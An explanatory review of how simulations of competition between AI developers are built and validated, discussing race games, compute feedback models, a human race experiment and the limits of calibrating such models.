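# Validating simulations of competition between AI developers

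## What the simulations represent and what it means to validate one

Simulations of competition between AI developers are models in which companies or states divide limited resources between making AI more capable and making it safe. Researchers use them to study how the speed of development and the likelihood of a catastrophic accident change when more competitors enter, computing power gets cheaper, or a government imposes a rule. Validating such a model means testing whether it represents the competition well enough for a stated purpose.

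These models centre on a company's choice between releasing a product now and holding it back for more testing, which risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes similar pressure on countries, which may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow development if they think other countries are not doing the same. Limited computing power, or compute, makes this choice harder. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) explains that an AI laboratory uses the same chips to serve customers, train stronger models and do safety research, so a chip used for one is unavailable for the others.

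Researchers cannot check a model of AI competition by rerunning the real competition, for example by going back three years and adding two more leading laboratories. A catastrophe caused by AI, the main focus of many of the models, has also not happened, so there is no record of how often different decisions lead to one. *How to Build Valid and Credible Simulation Models* (Law, 2022) points out that simulation often has to replace experiments that are disruptive, too expensive or impossible. Some of these simulations are much easier to check than others. Law contrasts a neighbourhood bank, which a modeller can observe, with a naval weapons system in 2035, and the AI race is much closer to the naval example, where nobody knows the location of the battle or what weapons the enemy will have.

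### The same two companies in three kinds of model

Suppose two companies, A and B, own the same number of chips. Each wants to be first to build a very powerful AI system, and an accident at either one would ruin both.

A game theorist would write down what each company gains from every combination of choices and then look for an equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither company would want to change on its own. If the equations can be solved on paper, no simulation is needed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) solves a game of this kind. Each firm picks a speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (racing flat out), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant rate below one. Once the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms face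 a risk of a disaster that ends their profits permanently. Tied firms both pause when they are slightly above the threshold and both race when they are far above it. When the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium even if the threshold rises almost as fast as a firm can go. A proof of this kind covers every value of the threshold's rate, not just the values that someone chose to simulate.

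Market structure matters once there are more than two companies, and it is the main subject of *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a game-theory model from the University of Chicago. Each firm in the model splits scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks), and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival. When a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains, in an account by the university's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it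 took part, so it may as well compete and hope to win. Giving every firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical number, and in markets with few firms the extra resources can make development safer. These results follow logically from the model's assumptions, so the open question is whether real companies resemble the firms in the model.

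A system-dynamics model is a simulation of accumulated quantities (stocks) that change at rates (flows) linked by feedback loops. For A and B the stocks might be compute, capability and safety knowledge. Gan's paper has equations of this type. Compute, K, doubles every six months. Capability, F, runs from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field, and it grows at the rate

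dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^½

Here x is the share of compute that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is the productivity of that research. Productivity rises tenfold between F = 0 and F = 1 because better AI helps to build better AI, which creates a feedback loop. Safety knowledge also accumulates, and a year of safety research at the baseline rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Some of the results are hard to guess. For example, if a laboratory halves its research share from 50 to 25 percent, the time from F = 0 to F = 1 rises only from 18 months to 22.1, because the slower laboratory reaches each later stage with more chips. The paper puts stocks and flows inside a game, since Gan lets competing laboratories choose x, whereas a pure system-dynamics model would fix it by a schedule or a rule.

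An agent-based model is a simulation in which separate actors follow decision rules and the overall outcome arises from their interactions. A and B become two pieces of code. A might cut corners whenever B gets two steps ahead, while B copies A's last move. They could play a race game, a repeated game in which developers choose between slower safe work and faster unsafe work. In the version in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe move costs something and gains one step. An unsafe move gains one and a half steps but raises the chance that the company, if it wins, loses everything it has earned. The race lasts at least five rounds, with a one in five chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The modeller runs the race thousands of times and counts the outcomes. Neither company has to calculate perfectly, and the modeller can easily add a regulator, a chip supplier or forty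 more companies. But the modeller has to write every rule, and each rule is another assumption to defend.

### Verification, calibration, validation and credibility

People often run these four words together, but a model can have any one of them without the next.

Verification means checking that the code matches the model's description. If the description gives an unsafe move one and a half steps, the program should add one and a half steps. The race between A and B could be fully verified but not calibrated, with every number picked for the modeller's convenience.

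Calibration means setting a model's parameters so that they, or the model's outputs, agree with data. Law gives the example of a drive-up bank where 219 gaps between car arrivals were recorded. An exponential distribution fits the gaps acceptably by two standard statistical tests, so a simulation of the bank can use it to generate arrivals. That input is then calibrated, but the simulation isn't validated until someone checks that its queues match the real ones.

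Economists often use "calibrated" more loosely, which matters when reading models of AI races. In Gan's baseline, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Both figures are judgments taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also imposes a research share of 50 percent, then adjusts the labs' sensitivity to the contest until racing labs choose that share. Reproducing the 50 percent share therefore doesn't validate the model, because the fitting guaranteed that result. Gan marks in a table which values are assumed, imposed or fitted, and states that the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates.

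Validation tests whether a model represents its subject well enough for a stated purpose, and credibility is the trust that users place in the model. A valid model can lack credibility if the decision-maker does not understand its assumptions or disagrees with them. Conversely, Law warns that an impressive 3-D animation can lead people to trust a model whose assumptions are wrong, because the animation does not show those assumptions. Credibility is warranted only when the model is good enough for its users' purpose.

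### Sargent's four activities

Sargent (2013), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, divides the checking of a model into four activities. The first, data validity, is checking that the data used to build and test the model are adequate and correct. For A and B, this might mean finding out where the figure for each company's chips came from. Conceptual model validation examines whether the theories and assumptions are reasonable for the model's purpose, including the assumption that an accident at A also ruins B. Verification checks the program. Operational validation checks whether the model's output is accurate enough for its purpose across the whole range of conditions in which people intend to use it. Sargent says modellers should set the required accuracy before they start building, or very soon after, and repeat the checks whenever they change the model. A failure in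 operational validation may come from a mistake in the data, the conceptual model or the program.

How far operational validation can go depends mostly on whether the system is observable, meaning that someone can collect data on how it behaves. If the system is observable, modellers can compare the model's output with data from the system, using statistical tests if there are enough data and graphs if there are not. If it is not observable, Sargent says they can compare the model with other models, or explore the model's own behaviour by varying the parameters, pushing them to extremes and asking experts whether the results look reasonable. He concludes that modellers usually cannot reach very high confidence in a model of a non-observable system.

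Competition between AI developers is only partly observable. Anyone can see when a company releases a model and what it charges. Outsiders see much less of how a company divides its chips between capability and safety, and nobody has data on AI catastrophes. A simulation may therefore be testable on only some of its outputs, and accurate predictions of release dates would be little evidence that its risk estimates are accurate.

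Comparison with other models is also of limited help. Sargent means comparison with other *valid* models, and it is hard to name one for the AI race. Both Gan and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra competitors push each company to race harder, but some of this agreement comes from shared assumptions, since both models offer a prize for arriving first and make everyone suffer from a catastrophe. Varying the assumptions of a single model can be more informative. Gan's result holds when the industry's total hazard, at a given research share, does not depend on the number of laboratories. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed hazard, research shares can fall as laboratories join, although total risk still rises in the cases that Gan calculates. Empirical researchers could therefore investigate whether total hazard, at a given research share, depends on the number of laboratories.

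### The test depends on the purpose

A model used for prediction needs to predict facts its builder did not know, so fitting the past is not enough. Modellers often build a model on the first half of a record and test it on the second. This is not enough either if they could see the second half all along, because they may be tempted to keep adjusting the model until it fits. A real test for A and B would be to state in January how many chips B will buy by December, then compare that forecast with what B bought.

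Explanation starts from something people have already observed. For example, some heads of AI companies call for regulation while investing billions in development. The Chicago model offers an explanation, which is that common rules would relieve the pressure on each of them to sacrifice safety. Judging this explanation means asking whether the mechanism is plausible, whether it works without finely tuned numbers, and whether it accounts for several observed patterns at once. Concern for the public good would also fit the same calls for regulation. This is an example of equifinality, in which different models fit the same observations equally well.

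A model that explores possibilities does not need to match the world, but it does need correct code and a thorough search of its parameters. The classic case is Thomas Schelling's agent-based model of housing. Schelling used it to show that a neighbourhood can become sharply segregated even if residents want only about 30 percent of their neighbours to be like themselves. That result is enough to refute the idea that sharp segregation must come from strong prejudice. The same model is inadequate for explaining how any particular city became segregated, because it provides no evidence about the cause there, which may well have been strong prejudice.

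Other models exist to support discussion. In participatory modelling, the people a model represents or affects help to build, test or interpret it, and one measure of success is whether participants come to understand where they agree and differ. A model could meet this measure even if its predictions were poor. Taking part can also lead people to overestimate how much evidence supports the result.

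The philosopher of science Wendy Parker argues in *Model Evaluation* (2020) that a model is adequate for a purpose when it suits the target, user, method of use, circumstances and goal together. Accuracy about the target is only part of this. Very accurate equations can fail as an explanation if they are too complicated for users to see what matters. A model is reliable for a type of use only if it would very probably succeed each time, so one lucky success is not enough.

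Parker is especially useful on scenarios, which can't be tested directly because at most one of them will happen. One example is a model of the Rhine delta that its builders used to compare Dutch water policies up to the end of this century. They tested it indirectly. They ran it on past years to see whether it put water levels in important lakes on the correct side of the threshold for serious damage, and they asked experts and local interests whether changes to the dikes in the model reduced flood damage by plausible amounts. The value of such a test depends on how closely the test case resembles the intended one. This is a serious difficulty for race models, since there is no earlier AI race to run them on.

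Climate scientists have had to apply the same reasoning to models already in use. Some recent climate models gave much more alarming estimates of future warming than decades of earlier work had. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* describes how scientists gave some of these models less weight, or none, when estimating warming, but still used them for some other variables.

In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) argues from a case in microbiome research that this approach can fail when the people who produce data are not the people who use them. Wallis is writing about models of data, but simulations of AI competition could easily have the same problem, because an economist who publishes one cannot know what a government official will later want to use it for.

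Whether Gan's model is adequate depends on its intended use. Its main result is that three racing laboratories get through the critical period in 18 months, while a common limit on research would stretch it to 69. This is a conditional projection, meaning it describes what would happen if the assumptions held. Within the scenario, the model can be used to study causes. The catastrophe probability is 75 percent under racing and 4.1 percent under the common limit. Removing the contest for the prize closes more than nine-tenths of that gap if the contest is removed first, or 65 percent on average over both possible orders of removal. The model is adequate for this purpose, but Gan reports that it stops working if the critical period is shorter than about 13 months, because no degree of sensitivity to the contest then makes laboratories choose the 50 percent research share. The model cannot be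 used to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, because the 75 percent is one of its inputs.

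## Race games with fixed rules and the experiment that tested them

Some models of AI competition are simple enough that a reader can check the main results by hand. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes an early one, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended, there is a disaster and every team gets nothing.

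A parameter called enmity sets how much the teams mind losing. At 0, a team is equally happy if a rival succeeds, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Disaster becomes more likely as enmity rises and, in most cases, as the number of teams grows. Surprisingly, more information can also increase the risk. With two teams, full enmity and a maximum capability of 1, the formulas give a one-half chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and a two-thirds chance if everyone knows every team's capability. The risk is higher in the second case because a leader who sees a rival close behind gives up safety to stay ahead.

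*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study a promise by the winner to donate part of any enormous profit. If the winner donates half the prize to causes that every firm values as much as its own profit, the effective enmity halves and firms choose more safety. If firms consider the donation 40 percent as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls by only three eighths. A forecast would need a real-world value for enmity, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure it.

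### A race over many rounds

The teams in Armstrong's model choose only once, so they cannot react to each other. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) built a race game in which two developers compete over many rounds, each working either safely or unsafely in each round. They explain that they used theory because data on the real race are hard to get.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in a typical short race |
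|---|---|---|
| W | Development steps needed to finish | 100 |
| B | Prize for finishing first | 10,000 |
| b | Market income that the developers share in each round | 4 |
| s | Steps per round for unsafe work (safe work takes 1) | 1.5 |
| c | Cost of working safely for one round | 1 |
| p | Risk of disaster for a developer who always works unsafely | 0 to 1 |

The developers split the market income in proportion to their speed. Two safe developers get 2 each and pay 1 each for safety, which leaves each with 1. If only one is safe, it ends the round with 0.6 and its unsafe rival with 2.4. Two unsafe developers get 2 each. A disaster wipes out everything the unsafe developer has earned. The risk is proportional to how often it worked unsafely, so a developer that did so in half the rounds faces a risk of p/2. The model can also include monitoring, which sometimes catches unsafe developers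 and leaves them with no earnings for that round.

Each developer follows one of three strategies. Always Safe and Always Unsafe make the same choice every round. Conditionally Safe starts with safe work and then copies what the rival did in the previous round.

Strategies spread by imitation in a population of 100 virtual developers. From time to time, one developer compares its average payoff with another's, and adopts the other's strategy with probability

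1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_other − f_own)))

Here f is the payoff and β measures how strongly success attracts imitators. When β is 0.1, a developer copies an equally successful developer half the time, and copies one that earns 10 more about 73 percent of the time. Very rarely, a developer tries a different strategy at random. Han and colleagues then calculate the share of time the population spends with each strategy in the long run. The developers never plan ahead or work out an equilibrium.

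### Where the two thresholds come from

The model counts payoffs per round. In a short race with the values above, the prize is worth B/W = 100 per round and the market income is only 4, so b and c can be ignored. Two safe developers finish together after W rounds and share the prize, so each gets B/(2W) per round. An unsafe developer needs W/s rounds, so it gets sB/W per round if it wins alone and avoids disaster.

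| Own strategy | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | B/2W | about 0 |
| Always Unsafe | (1 − p) · sB/W | (1 − p) · sB/2W |

Developers earn more in an all-safe population than in an all-unsafe one if

B/2W > (1 − p) · sB/2W

which simplifies to **p > 1 − 1/s**.

Imitation depends on a different comparison. Safety tends to win if a single safe developer is more likely to convert an unsafe population than a single unsafe developer is to convert a safe one. In a large population, this is true if safe developers earn more when half the population is safe and half is unsafe. That means comparing the sums of the two rows:

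B/2W + 0 > (1 − p) · (sB/W + sB/2W)

The right-hand side equals (1 − p) · 3sB/2W, so the condition is **p > 1 − 1/(3s)**. The 3 appears because an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, while a safe developer wins at most half.

With s = 1.5 the thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, developers earn more from unsafe work, and it also spreads. Above 0.78, the same is true of safe work. Han and colleagues call the range in between the dilemma zone, where all the developers would earn more if everyone were safe, but imitation leads them to unsafe work. Adding the Conditionally Safe strategy doesn't move either threshold. Against an unsafe rival, this strategy falls half a step behind in the first round and never catches up, so it gets none of the prize.

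An equilibrium analysis of the same payoffs gives a less definite answer. Once p is above 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67 when s = 1.5, all-safe and all-unsafe populations are both equilibria, because no developer in either would gain by switching alone. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* has a similar middle region, where racing and holding back are both equilibria, but in that model racing is no longer an equilibrium when the hazard is high enough. Imitation does lead to one outcome in Han's game, but this assumes that AI companies copy whichever rival is earning most.

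### How far the dilemma zone moves

Both thresholds rise with s, and the gap between them, 2/(3s), shrinks. With N teams, the lower threshold stays the same, but the upper one becomes 1 − 1/(N·H·s), where H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then wins.

| Speed advantage s | Safety pays everyone more above | Safety spreads above (two teams) | Safety spreads above (five teams) |
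|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Suppose the risk of disaster is 0.4. If s is 1.5, the race is in the dilemma zone, and Han and colleagues recommend regulation. If s is 2, the race is below the lower threshold, and they warn that enforcing safety would reduce welfare. The policy advice therefore depends on s, which nobody has measured at any company, and the value of 1.5 is an illustration. Estimating s would require knowing how long a company takes to build a system with its safety work and how long it would have taken without it.

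The thresholds also depend on counting payoffs per round. Two unsafe developers share the same prize as two safe ones but get it sooner, and a prize won in two thirds the time counts for one and a half times as much. If developers cared only about total winnings, everyone would do better with safety at any risk above zero, and imitation would favour safety above a risk of two thirds, whatever the value of s. So the claim that unsafe racing is sometimes best for everyone depends on how much an earlier prize is worth.

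Welfare in this model means the average payoff of the developers, and in the basic version a disaster hurts only the developer who caused it. Han and colleagues also test a version in which the safe rival loses its payoff too, and the short-race thresholds do not change. This is only weak reassurance, because a safe developer racing against an unsafe one has almost no payoff to lose. The model leaves out harm to people outside the race. Including it would make safety preferable at lower levels of risk.

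In very long races the dilemma can reverse, with developers being more careful than is good for their profits. When the prize is remote, market income matters most, and s no longer affects whether an all-safe or an all-unsafe population earns more. With b = 4, c = 1 and no monitoring, all developers would earn more from unsafe work if p is below 0.5, yet Conditionally Safe beats Always Unsafe once p is above 0.25. Han and colleagues suggest encouraging developers to take risks when p is between those values. A regulator using the model would therefore need to know how close the finish is as well as s and p.

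### Races on a network

In Han's population any developer can meet any other, but real companies compete with only some firms. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) uses an agent-based model to put the same game on networks. Each agent is either Always Safe or Always Unsafe, races against every neighbour, adds up its payoffs, and sometimes copies a neighbour who earns more.

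The researchers first tried a square lattice of 1,024 agents with four neighbours each. The results were almost the same as for the fully mixed population, and allowing eight neighbours made little difference. They then tried scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have very many links and most agents have few. Each network had 1,000 agents with four links on average, and they ran the simulation 25 times on each of ten networks of each type. Unsafe work became much less common across most of the dilemma zone, especially in networks where an agent's neighbours were often neighbours of each other. The zone got smaller but did not disappear. In long races, unsafe work sometimes persisted at risks where everyone would have done better by working safely.

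Hubs, the best-connected agents, have a large influence because they take part in many races. Cimpeanu and colleagues tested this by forcing some hubs to stay safe permanently. In short races, fixing a small number of hubs greatly reduced unsafe work in the dilemma zone. In long races, fixing only the largest hub, 0.1 percent of the population, was usually enough to make everyone safe, even where unsafe work would have been more profitable. They conclude that regulators may be able to concentrate on a few influential developers.

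That conclusion depends on the strong assumption that a hub with forty neighbours collects the payoffs of forty races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each agent's payoff by its number of neighbours, the benefit of scale-free networks mostly vanished and the results looked like those for the lattice. A company that sells in forty markets may well earn more than a company that sells in one, but it is much less clear that it could win forty separate prizes for the same breakthrough.

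Experiments with people give another reason for caution, although they used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a simpler game in which each player gains by not cooperating but both do better if both cooperate. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, analysed the choices of 400 people who played it on a square lattice, and noted that people in such experiments cooperate substantially less than theoretical models predict. Lattices hardly help in the AI model, so experiments on networks with hubs are more relevant. *How costly punishment, diversity, and density of connectivity influence cooperation* reports that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran human experiments on both lattices and networks with hubs, and concluded that neither favours cooperation. That paper's own simulation of 625 players found that diversity does help,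 but only when the players also have fewer connections. The human experiments suggest that people may not copy their neighbours in the way the network model requires, but they do not refute the model, because the race game has different payoffs.

### Testing the race game on people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a direct test of the race game, run between June 2024 and July 2025. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for finding study participants. Of these, 340 finished, and most of the rest ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant, and received £2 for taking part plus a bonus that depended on their results.

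The payoffs in each round came from Han's model. Each player earned 1 if both worked safely and 2 if both worked unsafely. If only one worked unsafely, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. An unsafe choice therefore earned 1.4 more than a safe one whatever the opponent did. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2. The steps and the stopping rule were the same as in the race between companies A and B described earlier, so an unsafe move gained an extra half step and nobody knew which round would be the last.

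Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. Their chance of a setback was the share of rounds they had played unsafely multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, a winner who had played unsafely in six of nine rounds, with a maximum of 60 percent, would face a 40 percent risk.

This version has no finish line, so unsafe work doesn't bring the prize any sooner and the thresholds of 0.33 and 0.78 do not carry over. Over the expected nine rounds, two players who are always safe earn 50 + 9 = 59 each. Two who are always unsafe earn 50 + 18 = 68 each, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. Both players are therefore better off if both are safe when the maximum risk is above 1 − 59/68, or about 0.13. If players could only be always safe or always unsafe, both being safe and both being unsafe would each be an equilibrium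 when the maximum risk is between about 0.52 and 0.92. If we add up the rows as before, imitation would favour safety when the maximum risk is above about 0.66.

The 60 and 90 percent groups are on opposite sides of both that line and Han's original 0.78. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the hypothesis that people would work more safely at 90 percent, publishing it before they collected the data. The prediction failed, because from the second round onwards participants made unsafe choices 55.8 percent of the time when the maximum was 60 percent and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. They also predicted that people's attitude to risk, as shown by a separate gambling task, would affect how often they made unsafe choices, and that prediction failed too.

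The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing that people were not behaving as the original model predicted. Participants in this group made unsafe choices 64.0 percent of the time, significantly more than in either of the other groups. But the comparison is confounded because the groups played at different times and differed in nationality. South Africans made up 69 percent of the people analysed in the 10 percent group, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group and 43 percent in the 90 percent group. After the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

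### What seemed to drive unsafe choices

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other explanations, using 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. They describe this analysis as exploratory. The best predictor was the opponent's last move. In a model without interactions between the predictors, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just worked unsafely.

The size of this effect depends on the analysis. For a player who has just worked safely, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplies the odds of an unsafe choice by 1.9 in the researchers' fuller main model. In the type of analysis they had preregistered, which allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play, the figure is only 1.3 and narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. Some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout, which would make each player's choices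 look like a response to the other's.

The evidence that falling behind makes people unsafe is weaker than the paper's title implies. If both players had just worked safely, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant, and no longer so when the researchers left the player's first move out of the model. Among players who had just worked unsafely, the estimates suggest that leaders were more likely to do so again. The simplest model, which averages over these situations, also shows a weak sign that leaders were slightly less safe.

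The later paper *Humans Are More Diverse*, which is mainly about language models playing this game, reanalyses the human data and also finds that the opponent's last move matters most. This is a useful check on the statistics but not a replication, because the data are the same and both Fernández Domingos and Han are among its authors. The paper sorts the participants into four rough types. About half started aggressively and tended to reciprocate, 39 percent started cautiously, and only 5.6 percent belonged to the type labelled "reciprocal catch-up".

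A more basic problem is that every participant had a rival. Without a comparison group facing the same payoffs and risks alone, the experiment can't show how much unsafe work was due to competition and how much to the extra 1.4 units per round. The researchers also warn that their estimates are associations, because each move depends on everything that came before it. So the experiment gives moderate support to a decision rule in which paid participants in a short race tend to answer a rival's unsafe work with their own. This is useful because Conditionally Safe includes this kind of response, and the network model left it out.

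Applying the result to companies is a much larger step. The participants were individuals playing for a £2 prize, with no boards, regulators or reputations to consider. They could also see their opponent's last choice and accumulated risk. AI companies know far less about each other's safety work, so they may not be able to follow the rule even if they want to. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that more transparency could reduce the pressure to match unsafe behaviour. Their experiment can't test this because every participant had full information, and even then more than half of the choices were unsafe. In Armstrong's model, more information about rivals' capabilities usually makes things worse.

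The game also differs from real competition in that only winners face a setback. When the maximum risk is high, a player can do well by staying half a step behind an unsafe opponent and collecting the round payments while the opponent takes the risk. A real company in second place can still release a dangerous system, and it can suffer from an accident at the leading company.

### Does the revised model pass a test?

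Fernández Domingos and Han responded to the failed prediction with a new evolutionary model that adds a fourth strategy to the three from Han's game. The new strategy starts with unsafe work and then copies the opponent. They included it because many participants had started unsafely and then reacted to their opponent. It is very effective against Always Safe because one unsafe move followed by safe ones wins the race by half a step, and in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, the chance of a setback is only 10 percent.

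A comparison with the predictions reported in *Humans Are More Diverse* shows that the new model still predicts the human results very poorly when imitation is strong (β = 2).

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices by participants | Prediction with strong imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 99.2% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 1.9% |

The researchers get a much better match by setting the rate of random strategy changes to 5 percent and reducing β to 0.01. The fitted model then has more unsafe work at 10 percent and only a small difference between 60 and 90 percent. But with β this low, a player copies someone who earns 10 units more only 52.5 percent of the time, barely above chance. The model fits largely because its central mechanism, the imitation of success, has become very weak.

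This is calibration rather than validation, because the researchers chose the strategies after studying the participants' behaviour and then chose β to match three numbers from the same experiment. Those numbers are also easy to match because they are close together. A model in which people make unsafe choices 60 percent of the time, whatever the risk, comes within about four percentage points of all three.

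Before the data from the 10 percent group came in, an updated version of the model had suggested that a lower risk would produce a clearer difference, and the result was in that direction. The model deserves some credit for this, but almost any model would predict more unsafe work when the penalty is less likely, and the difference in nationalities makes the result harder to interpret.

The researchers could run a stronger test cheaply by keeping the four strategies, β and the rate of random changes the same, publishing a prediction for a maximum risk of 30 percent or a prize of 20 units, and then recruiting new participants. If they randomly assigned participants to all the groups at the same time, and had one group play without a rival, they could also find out whether competition itself makes people act less safely.

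## Feedback models of technology, compute and regulation

In the race games, winning a round does not make a developer faster in the next one. Real companies reinvest, so a company that sells more AI services can buy more chips, train a better model and then sell even more. System-dynamics models are designed to represent this kind of growth.

In a feedback model, a company's chips can be treated as a stock, with purchases and breakdowns as its flows. A loop is reinforcing if an increase in a stock leads to a further increase, and balancing if it leads to a decrease. Suppose a company's sales pay each year for new chips equal to 30 percent of its stock, while 20 percent of the stock wears out. The reinforcing loop through sales is stronger than the balancing loop through wear, so the stock grows by 10 percent a year. If 35 percent wore out, the stock would shrink. Whether an early lead in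 AI lasts also depends on the relative strength of reinforcing and balancing loops, but more loops are involved.

### A leader and a follower

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026), an economist at the American research organisation RAND, asks when a temporary lead in AGI becomes lasting economic dominance. The model has two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower, and its stocks are the gaps between them. The technology gap, x, is the difference in output per unit of labour, human or AI. The deployment gap, z, is the difference in how widely the two economies use AI, and h is the gap in hardware. All the gaps are on a logarithmic scale, so 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much.

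With slightly simplified notation, the equations are:

dx/dt = φ − a·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x − b·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μ·y − c·h

| Symbol | Meaning | Range per year |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's head starts in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| a | How fast the technology gap closes as knowledge spreads (negative if better AI speeds up AI research enough to widen the gap) | −0.50 to 0.30 |
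| b | How fast the deployment gap closes | 0.09 to 0.36 |
| c | How fast the hardware gap closes | 0.10 to 0.37 |
| β | How much deployment improves technology, through experience and data | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much an income lead adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

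Hardware shortages enter the equations twice. A bloc learns only from the AI systems it has the hardware to run, so β multiplies the smaller of z and h. The τ term also reduces deployment when it exceeds the available hardware.

In Sytsma's fast-capital version, investment in factories, buildings and other capital responds immediately to higher productivity, and the income gap y equals x + z when hardware is plentiful or x + h when it is scarce. In the slow-capital version, the full effect on income takes years.

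### When a lead feeds itself

Suppose that hardware is plentiful and the head starts have faded. Only four terms then matter for technology and deployment. The technology gap widens if βz is greater than ax, which means that z/x is greater than a/β. The deployment gap widens if ρx is greater than bz, which means that z/x is less than ρ/b. Both can widen together only if a/β is less than ρ/b, or

**βρ > ab**

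The left side is the strength of the loop in which deployment improves technology and technology increases deployment. The right side is the product of the two rates at which the gaps would close on their own. If the left side is larger, even a tiny lead grows, which Sytsma calls the development flywheel. The flywheel does not require an intelligence explosion, Sytsma's term for AI that speeds up AI research. With an intelligence explosion, a is negative and the left side is always larger.

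When hardware is scarce, a slower loop replaces this one, because the leader has to turn extra income into hardware before it can deploy more AI and learn from it. Applying the same reasoning to x and h, with fast capital, gives the condition βμ > a(c − μ) when a > 0 and c > μ. The new loop is usually much weaker because μ is at most 0.1, while ρ can be as high as 1.

Two of Sytsma's illustrative cases show how much hardware supply matters. In the "stable gap" case, a, b and c are all 0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. The lead would grow with plentiful hardware, because 0.08 is greater than 0.0225. It would shrink with scarce hardware, because 0.01 is less than 0.015, but would take about 30 years to halve. In the flywheel case, a, b and c are all 0.2, β and ρ are both 0.9 and μ is 0.1. The gaps would double every year with plentiful hardware and every four and a half years with scarce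 hardware.

The shortage also protects the leader in the flywheel case, because the follower can't deploy more AI without hardware and has less income to buy it with. In Sytsma's extreme example, the leader is 100 times richer and spends 10 percent of its income on hardware, so the follower would need ten years of its entire income to match one year of that spending. Slow capital gives the follower more time, but when hardware is plentiful it can't make a widening gap shrink.

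### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, 500 for each combination of capital (fast or slow) and head start (3, 6, 12 or 24 months). Each run drew its parameters at random, with every value in a range equally likely. The program recorded the gaps at eight points from the start to year 20.

Sytsma counts any run with a self-widening gap as showing a decisive economic advantage, and separately reports the runs in which the leader becomes 100 times richer within 20 years.

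| Head start | Gap closes: fast / slow capital | Leader 100 times richer: fast / slow capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% / 23.6% | 45.8% / 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% / 22.2% | 52.8% / 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% / 20.0% | 56.6% / 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% / 20.2% | 62.0% / 58.4% |

A longer head start makes extreme outcomes more common but hardly changes how often the gap closes. The equations imply this, because the head start sets the size of the lead when the feedback loops become the main influence, and the loops then determine whether it grows. In the remaining 28 percent of runs the gap is widening, but after 20 years the leader is on average only about 30 percent richer, which few people would call dominance.

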